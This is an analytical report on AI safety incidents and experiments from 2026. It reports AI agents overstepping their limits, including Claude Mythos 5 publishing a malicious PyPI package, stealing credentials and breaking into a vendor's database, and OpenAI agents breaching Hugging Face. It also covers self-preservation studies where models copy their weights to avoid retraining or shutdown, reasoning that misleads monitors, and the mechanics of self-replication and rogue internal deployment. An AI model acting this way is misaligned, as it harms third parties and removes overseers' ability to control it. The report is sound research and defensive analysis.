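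Another weakness is that maintainers may merge their own changes with little review. Mythos 5 often said it thought the maintainer was fake partly because the maintainer opened and merged changes within about a minute. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this typical of people who work with AI agents. A person can hardly read much code in that time, yet the same project rejected the stranger's pull request. A coding agent submitting the same change from the maintainer's own account would probably have met far less resistance. Requiring a second person to approve every change would cover that case, provided that the agent couldn't supply the second person.

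Monitoring an agent's reasoning might catch an attack before a reviewer has to. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise what Mythos 5 writes while it works, and The Record reports that at one point this model refused to continue or to assist with social engineering or account compromise. A simple monitor could have raised an alarm at such a refusal. However, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's false justifications can mislead a monitor too. They note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because the reasoning made it look legitimate.

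## Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package: the PyPI incident of 2026

Before the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 had already put malicious code on strangers' machines. Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skills and believed the test was offline. Anyone with an account can publish a new package on the PyPI registry, so the model didn't have to persuade a maintainer that time.

### The run and its discovery

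Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a test in which the agent had to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the agent in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But there was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test, and a misconfiguration left the test machines online. The prompt also did not limit where the agent could look.

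The agent found instructions in the invented company's documents telling developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic said it was unsure whether the test's designers had intended this solution, but thought it plausible that they had. Publishing the package would have harmed nobody if the registry had been simulated.

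The run lasted about 1,880 actions. The agent reached the real internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. It didn't publish anything until around action 1,400 because it first needed an account. It then published three versions of the package.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database. The agent hadn't known this company existed when it published the package.

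PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic originally reported about 90 minutes in its September assessment but corrected the figure the next day. According to the July account, PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. The agent continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

Anthropic found the run on 24 July, while reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It had begun the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported two other break-ins from the same review. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not said when the PyPI incident happened, only that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. So the package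 may have looked like ordinary malware for anywhere from days to more than three months before anyone learned that an AI agent had published it.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish the package.

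The July account already contained evidence against this explanation. Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the date on the computers was in 2026.

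By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also admitted that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what the models had written.

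Another reason for optimism in July was an unreleased research model that had broken into a different company's system but stopped when it realised the company was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times for the September assessment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the four incidents, the last of which Anthropic found in August, are a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than independent model failures, because all of them happened in one partner's test environments. The shared environment explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 attacked once it was online. Mythos 5 also attacked a stranger's project in the UK test, which used a different environment where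 it knew it had internet access.

### Replaying the run with different evidence

Anthropic reached the new explanation mainly by reading what the agent wrote and did during the run. It also tested the explanation by resampling, which means restarting the model partway through the recorded run, changing something it has just read, and seeing whether it acts differently. The table shows the main results for Mythos 5.

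| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 then did |
|---|---|
| Technical signs that the systems were real | Said much more often that the target might be real (88%, up from about 11%), but went ahead about as often |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
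| A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less.

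In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly recognised such signs after only three of its actions, about 1% of the total. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked directly whether each output looked real, and they apparently hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access, which gave the original agent some reason to doubt what it saw. But after hundreds of signs that the internet was real, the agent should have started to doubt the prompt instead.

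As the run went on, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When the researchers paused the run and asked about this, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after committing to its plan. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27%, compared with 13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

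Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are designed to read a model's internal state directly. In 19% of the actions where the agent called its environment simulated, one tool indicated that the model internally represented the environment as real. But the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

The replays also have limits. Each one starts from a record in which the agent has already begun to misbehave, another model generates the responses to the agent's new actions, and a third model grades the result. Anthropic is less confident in the replays than in the agent's written reasoning and answers to questions, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages.

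The UK researchers got a partly different result. In their replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after they added statements that the internet and the maintainer were real. This may be because they edited a long summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read. Anthropic's statement lost much of its effect within three turns, so its position clearly matters. But the two teams also used different runs and wording.

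### Possible causes in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it regrets one training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. For example, some tasks were impossible, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting that. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time.

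Anthropic later trained a version with a wider range of these tasks and tested it in 12 simulated scenarios. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The UK researchers suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions. Anthropic found mild cases of Mythos 5 doing this during training, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, but they fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training went on. The decline is evidence against a simple version of the suspicion, though Anthropic isn't sure how closely these mild cases are related to what happened on PyPI.

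### Newer models in a simulated version

Anthropic then built a simulated hacking test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as publishing a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

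The two newer models improve on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 21% and 22% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad, so comparing the newer models only with it overstates the progress.

Anthropic questions how realistic the test was. The program that ran it tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. These rates, like those from the UK simulations, may therefore not carry over to the real internet.

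The UK researchers reported figures of 1% or less for the two newer models, but they counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders, while Anthropic counted several other kinds of harm. Both found that Mythos 5 was the worst model they tested, and that finding is better supported than any of the percentages.

Anthropic also found that monitors that check actions as they happen would have caught the PyPI attack, but that the model's reasoning would probably have misled the monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards.

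### What METR has published

Almost all the evidence about the incident comes from Anthropic. In September, the company announced that METR, which is also reviewing the UK transcripts, had agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. METR was to have access to the transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. Two reports it published on Anthropic in the autumn deal with other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's own report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An independent report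 on the PyPI incident might have similar gaps.

Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run, so outsiders can check Anthropic's account of what the agent wrote and did. Repeating the replays would also require access to Mythos 5.

### How close this came to self-propagation

The agent carried out the attack with only a new account on a public registry and no rights over anyone's repository or pipeline. The incident shows that an AI agent can publish malicious code, get it to run on other people's machines and use what it steals there, without a person directing the individual steps. The Shai-Hulud worms had done the same with a fixed program.

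According to Anthropic, the package collected credentials and sent them to the agent. Unlike those worms, it wasn't built to spread. The malware ran on the 15 machines, but the agent itself ran only in the test environment. Anthropic found no attempt by the agent to copy itself out, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, unlike in the UK test. This means it didn't hide what it was doing from its operators. But the package itself was deceptive, because it looked like the one named in the company's instructions and contained code that whoever installed it wouldn't have expected.

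Anthropic says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are active. This is reasonable for the attack as a whole, but some of its models also ignored limits outside hacking exercises. When Anthropic gave its models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and the newest model, Mythos 5.1, in none.

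### Scanning and removal by the registry

Developers create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, according to PyPI (2026). Outside security researchers regularly scan packages and report malware through a priority channel. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggered the package's removal. But if it is right about the 15 systems, the only machines known to have run the package were used to look for malware.

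One of those machines also gave access to the vendor's database. Anthropic believes that the vendor's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner that runs unknown code should treat every package as unsafe and hold no credentials that work anywhere else. Ordinary users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new packages, but a company that scans new packages can't, because its job is to run them before others do.

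Fast removal protected almost everyone else, partly because the package was new and few people had any reason to install it. With a popular package, the same delay can do far more harm. During an attack that PyPI described in April 2026, people downloaded malicious versions of litellm, a library for working with language models, more than 119,000 times, and PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. Removing Mythos 5's package did not prevent the agent from trying again. To stop it, PyPI would have had to block its account and any others it created, or somebody would have had to trace the package to Anthropic.

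One quick removal is little evidence of how many malicious packages the scanners catch. A package they missed might never become publicly known. One group of attackers kept publishing malicious packages on npm for three years. Mythos 5's package came from a new account and stole credentials as soon as someone installed it. A harmful change released by the usual maintainer of an established project would give a scanner fewer warning signs.

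### Isolating the test

Cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented the incident, whatever the model believed. Anthropic agrees and admits that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence without making sure it was in place.

Some of Anthropic's tests had been online for months before the company first noticed in July 2026. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, had happened that January. Anthropic's first search missed it because the company had left out a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

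Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and to verify this before every test. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. The incident happened because two companies each misunderstood the setup, and these checks address that failure. They can't guarantee isolation, because a model may find a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face.

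The new rules also require testers to state what is out of scope and to phrase limits as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and the connection turns out to be open, the statement is false, and the model has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply. Better wording should help, but the replays suggest it isn't enough for a run of almost 2,000 actions, because Mythos 5 stopped less than half the time even when it had been reminded only three turns earlier.

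Testers should also check that the task can be solved, and a model should have a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model used that option every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented it from doing so, and the model then broke into a stranger's system.

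A coding agent doing real work is harder to isolate completely because it often has to download other people's packages. But it rarely needs to create accounts or publish anything, so its operator can limit its connections to approved sources and keep publishing credentials out of its reach. Both limits hold even if the agent misjudges its situation.

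## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves

Claude Mythos 5 got its code to run on 15 outside machines, but the agent never left Anthropic's test environment. In laboratory experiments, other models have set up working copies of themselves on new machines, nearly always because researchers told them to. Such experiments measure whether a model can copy itself if it tries, but provide little evidence about whether it would try without being told to.

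### From separate skills to a complete copy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the July test, began by testing the skills a model needs to copy itself one at a time. Its benchmark RepliBench, published in 2025, covers four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there and keeping access to it. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

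The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. They also attempted each task separately, which is easier than completing them all in sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). AISI thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

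A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence, first with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). A commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepted that the system could copy its weights and harness, and could adapt when something went wrong, but noted that the system didn't meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

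The group then tested 32 systems ten times each in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They counted a copy as a success only if it was running, had the same functions as the original and could survive without it. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers gave each agent access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

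They mainly chose models with downloadable weights, because a copy based on a closed model would still depend on the company's server.

### Palisade's experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, also required the agent to break into the target server. The server ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. Once inside, the agent had to copy a model and its harness there and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

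The table shows the main results. Percentages in the fourth column leave out runs in which the model refused the task, while the last column counts refusals as failures.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) | 27.1% |
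| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) | 14.6% |

The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, but this could be due to chance, since there were so few runs, or to the different harnesses the two models used.

Older models could already break in reliably. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29 in 36 runs, not counting runs where it refused. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in moving the weights and getting the model to run.

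Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Researchers gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the US, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement. The researchers then ended the experiment.

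This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B had a success rate of 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the targets also differed. With only one attempt per copy, those rates would produce an unbroken chain of three about once in 900 tries. An agent outside a laboratory could make more than one attempt, and a more capable model would be more likely to succeed.

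The targets were easy to break into because each had one simple flaw and no firewall, limit on repeated requests or intrusion detection. The web application also held login details for the whole server, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and instructed it to copy itself. The target also needed enough disk space and graphics processors (GPUs), the specialised chips that run large models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with such chips.

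The closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model instead. The 81% result is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 can set up a language model on a machine it has broken into, but not that Claude can escape from Anthropic.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models acting on their own. Their view is consistent with the experiment, in which a person started every attack.

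Copying a model is easy to notice on a monitored network because it involves a very large file transfer and unusual GPU use. Air and colleagues point out that such transfers and GPU use are normal at companies that work with AI. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each copy takes with the median of ten days companies take to detect an intrusion. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, since that median covers all kinds of intrusions, including many that move far less data.

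### Spreading across a whole network

A month after Palisade's study, researchers in Canada and the UK reported a similar experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They built a worm around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common security weakness. In 15 week-long runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

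The worm installed the model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Other machines received the harness and sent their prompts to an infected machine that had the model. Because the model ran on infected machines, no AI company could have cut off the worm's access to it.

Unlike the Shai-Hulud worms, which followed a fixed program, this worm worked out an attack for each machine, so fixing one flaw would not have stopped it. By reading published warnings, it exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. But people had designed the worm to spread, and they deliberately gave it no way to hide its tracks. The experiment doesn't show how long such a worm would go unnoticed if someone were looking for it.

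In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to replicate but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process.

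These tests were also simplified, as Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and that small self-replicating systems might follow soon after. They expected the number of copies to take days to double. Such systems would probably depend on widely available, poorly secured devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). There seems to be no public report so far of such a system outside a test.

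A model might also reproduce without copying its weights exactly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested small models that reproduced by copying their weights with random changes or by training a successor. Selection improved them over the generations. However, Hintze considers training a successor technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

### The size of the weights

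Palisade's agents sent weights directly from one machine to another. A software package has much less room. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights of a model with 122 billion parameters take up

122,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 244,000,000,000 bytes, or 244 gigabytes.

The version Palisade used took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. GitHub has long refused ordinary repository files larger than 100 mebibytes (about 105 megabytes), and PyPI's long-standing default limits are 100 megabytes per file and 10 gigabytes per project. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would be more than 2,400 times PyPI's file limit and 24 times its project limit. Even the 9-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's tests would take up 18 gigabytes at that precision.

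The largest Shai-Hulud file mentioned earlier was 11.7 megabytes, so Palisade's 119 gigabytes is about 10,000 times as large. A transfer of that size is easier to notice or block, and AI companies can limit how much data leaves their systems.

A harness doesn't contain these billions of numbers, so it can fit into a normal package, as OpenClaw does. Instructions are even smaller. The prompt in the malicious Trivy extension was 12 kilobytes, roughly one twenty-millionth of 244 gigabytes.

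Pan and colleagues would not count a harness or a set of instructions as a complete copy if it depended on the original's model. But pipeline defenders can't rely on size limits to block either one, because those limits are a strong obstacle only to weights inside a package.

### Tests of inclination

Most evidence that models try to copy themselves without a direct order comes from situations that researchers designed to encourage it. Air and colleagues summarise one of the strongest cases, in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus in 2024 on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves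 after learning that they would be replaced.

Pan and colleagues used a less direct prompt. Their agent was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people planned to shut it down. In some trials, it copied itself to another machine to keep pursuing its long-term goal. This shows that a model can identify copying as a way to avoid shutdown, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

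Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the broadest test, described in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They tested 21 models without telling them to replicate, and report that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Each agent managed an online service that could run as several identical instances. In one scenario, the agent had to keep the service from becoming overloaded. In the other, it had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting instances down.

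How often an agent started more instances than it needed depended heavily on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 never started too many when dealing with an overload, but did so in 90% of trials when the service was being shut down. Qwen2.5-72B started too many in every overload trial and in none of the shutdown trials.

A human administrator would normally start more instances in either situation, and the instructions for the second task included that the agent "must take appropriate measures" to keep the service running. The study's definition of self-replication includes copying the weights, but the closed models ran on their companies' servers, so their weights were not copied. Starting seven instances when two would be enough is wasteful and could be harmful on a real system, but it is only weak evidence that a model would install itself somewhere without authorization.

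Zhang and colleagues also added a rule against using the system's resources, and then a warning that failure would lead to shutdown. OpenAI's o4-mini added instances in two of ten trials without the warning and in three of ten with it. They conclude that the warning made the model more willing to break the rule, but the difference could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the rule perfectly, but Claude Sonnet 4 added instances in every trial, although they write that both Claude models obeyed it perfectly.

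Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of Palisade's first set of tasks. It objected to breaking into the server without permission, so the refusals don't show that it objected to making a copy. It was also inconsistent, refusing none of the tasks in the second stage and 78% in the third.

Testers have not reported models copying themselves without encouragement. AISI's December 2025 report found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, but it covered only models released up to October 2025. Since then, Mythos 5 has attacked real people and companies in two sets of tests, and the published analyses describe no attempt to copy itself elsewhere. The lack of a reported attempt is useful evidence because the model had internet access and was already ignoring limits. However, it was pursuing a short hacking task, and a copy of itself would not obviously have helped.

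### What the newest evaluations add

The latest company assessments cover related behaviour more than self-copying. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get round network restrictions or safety filters during internal use. It put the frequency below 0.01%. An agent copying itself out would probably have to get round such restrictions, but it could also do so for many other reasons, such as to download a missing file.

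In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the recent hacking incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

When models can tell they are being tested, it is harder to rule out that they are inclined to copy themselves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is hard to know how well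 a good audit result predicts what a model will do in unsupervised work.

Companies have also given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then as one that called for further checks, and in 2026 removed it from its capability thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer decides whether a model can be released. These changes seem badly timed, because capability rose sharply in Palisade's tests over the same period. A company could reasonably reply that hacking ability and general misalignment matter more, and that testing for those would catch much of the danger.

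### The missing test of a build pipeline

No published experiment seems to have involved an AI agent trying to spread copies of itself through a build pipeline. Pan and colleagues gave their agents access to the next machine. Palisade's agents and the worm built by Guan and colleagues broke into machines over a network. None of them had to get a change past a maintainer, through an automated build and onto a stranger's computer as part of a package.

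Other experiments cover parts of that route. In its simulations, AISI counted agents' attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders, but the code was meant to solve a hacking challenge and did not contain the agent. Guan and colleagues mention an earlier study of prompts that copied themselves between AI email assistants. Those instructions spread from agent to agent, but through messages rather than software.

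The success rates from these experiments can't be used to estimate success in a pipeline. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate doesn't measure how often a reviewer would accept a harmful change, how quickly a registry would remove a package, or whether anyone would install it. Spreading through a pipeline would also leave records of changes and releases, which a direct break-in avoids. Neither experiment measured how long a copy would go undetected, because Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection and Guan and colleagues chose not to study concealment.

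## The pipelines of AI companies themselves

A large model's weights are far too big for an ordinary software package. Size is much less of an obstacle inside the company that trained the model, because its systems routinely copy the weights from storage to suitable hardware whenever staff start a test, release a new version or need more capacity. AI agents also write much of the code around these systems, so an agent may work on the software that controls which models run and where.

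An agent in this position would need permission to start jobs on machines that can read the weights, or to change the software that starts those jobs. It wouldn't have to get past a stranger's review or break into a server with the right chips. Companies can withhold both permissions from an agent that only needs to edit code.

### A copy that leaves and a copy that stays

Anthropic's reports separate self-exfiltration from a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which an unauthorised model keeps running on the company's own machines.

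A copy that leaves the company has to get a very large file past limits on outgoing data, then find hardware and a way to pay for it. Once it runs elsewhere, its developer can no longer switch it off. A copy that stays doesn't face these difficulties, but the company can shut it down as soon as someone finds it. Until then it could do more damage than one outside, because it would be close to the company's research, its other models and the code that trains their successors.

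Agents could create an unauthorised deployment without a second copy of the weights by starting extra sessions of a model the company already runs. Only the harness or the instructions would be new. This would still be self-propagation, even though nothing would have left the company.

### How likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are

Anthropic seems to have published the most detailed assessments. Its researchers Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on the models it had deployed by summer 2025. They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

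In February 2026, Anthropic divided this risk into eight pathways. They include self-exfiltration, rogue internal deployment, planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and poisoning those models' training data. The last two would let a model influence its successors without copying itself. For each pathway, the company names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength, as METR (2026) explained in its review of a related report.

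The latest assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Like the September system card, it rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low. An article carried by the trading platform Webull also reports this change.

Much of the August argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If models can't hide misconduct well, the fact that nobody has seen serious misconduct is good evidence that there has been little of it.

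For harm it could reverse, Anthropic adds that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would happen where monitoring is active, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. For example, if monitoring had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of five would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

That calculation is less reassuring about weights leaving the company. The first attempt still has only a 50% chance of being stopped, and if it succeeds, catching the next four doesn't bring the weights back. Anthropic assesses irreversible harm separately and thinks it would most likely come through self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment. It thinks such harm from internal use is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is already known or appears only in particular situations, but only "somewhat likely"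 to be if a model has a hidden fault that affects its behaviour generally. For that case, it relies more on its judgement that such a severe fault is very unlikely to exist.

The reasoning is sound if the claim about covert capabilities is right, but that claim is hard to test because a model that was good at hiding misconduct would also leave a clean record. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The Hugging Face incident has also made Anthropic less confident that ordinary training wouldn't produce misalignment as severe as the company can produce deliberately.

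### Self-replication as a safety threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication less weight in their safety policies over time, and Anthropic no longer has a capability threshold for it. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, took effect on 8 July.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework reclassified autonomous replication as a research category, a label for areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet all the criteria for its main categories. The framework reserves those main categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

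Anthropic continued to assess the risk after dropping the threshold. In April 2026, it assessed self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment separately for Claude Mythos Preview, as it had in February. These assessments cover whether a model would be inclined to copy itself and whether anyone would stop it, while a capability threshold covers only whether it could. The broader assessment is more informative for a company whose models can already set up other models on new machines.

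A judgement that the overall risk is "low" is also harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on confidential details of security and monitoring. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a replication test and compare the result with a published limit. A company could keep both by setting a fixed test result that would oblige it to publish a fuller assessment.

### What outside reviewers add

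For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents it assessed plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is compatible with Anthropic's low rating, because starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it running long enough to cause a catastrophe. But it makes an unauthorised internal copy a present concern for these companies. The assessment ended on 16 March, before the most serious incidents of the summer.

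METR's review of Anthropic's August report was much more limited, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. METR says that nothing was redacted and that Anthropic's comments didn't change the review's conclusions. It expects different terms for future reviews.

Other critics have focused on what Anthropic admitted. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists among the disclosures in Anthropic's report a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. This matters even if the report is right about Anthropic's models, because its argument assumes that monitoring covers most of what they do.

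A correction elsewhere in the August report raises the same concern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to low. Although the oversight didn't involve self-copying, Anthropic said that finding it led the company to consider other, similar problems more likely, and a company can't monitor a system it has left out of its assessment.

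### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents getting out of a company's internal systems began with an OpenAI hacking test. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and were supposed to find and exploit software flaws inside an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, an experimental research model was responsible for most of what followed, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't intend to release it.

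The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. On 8 July they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, as a suspected source of the answers, and got in with credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

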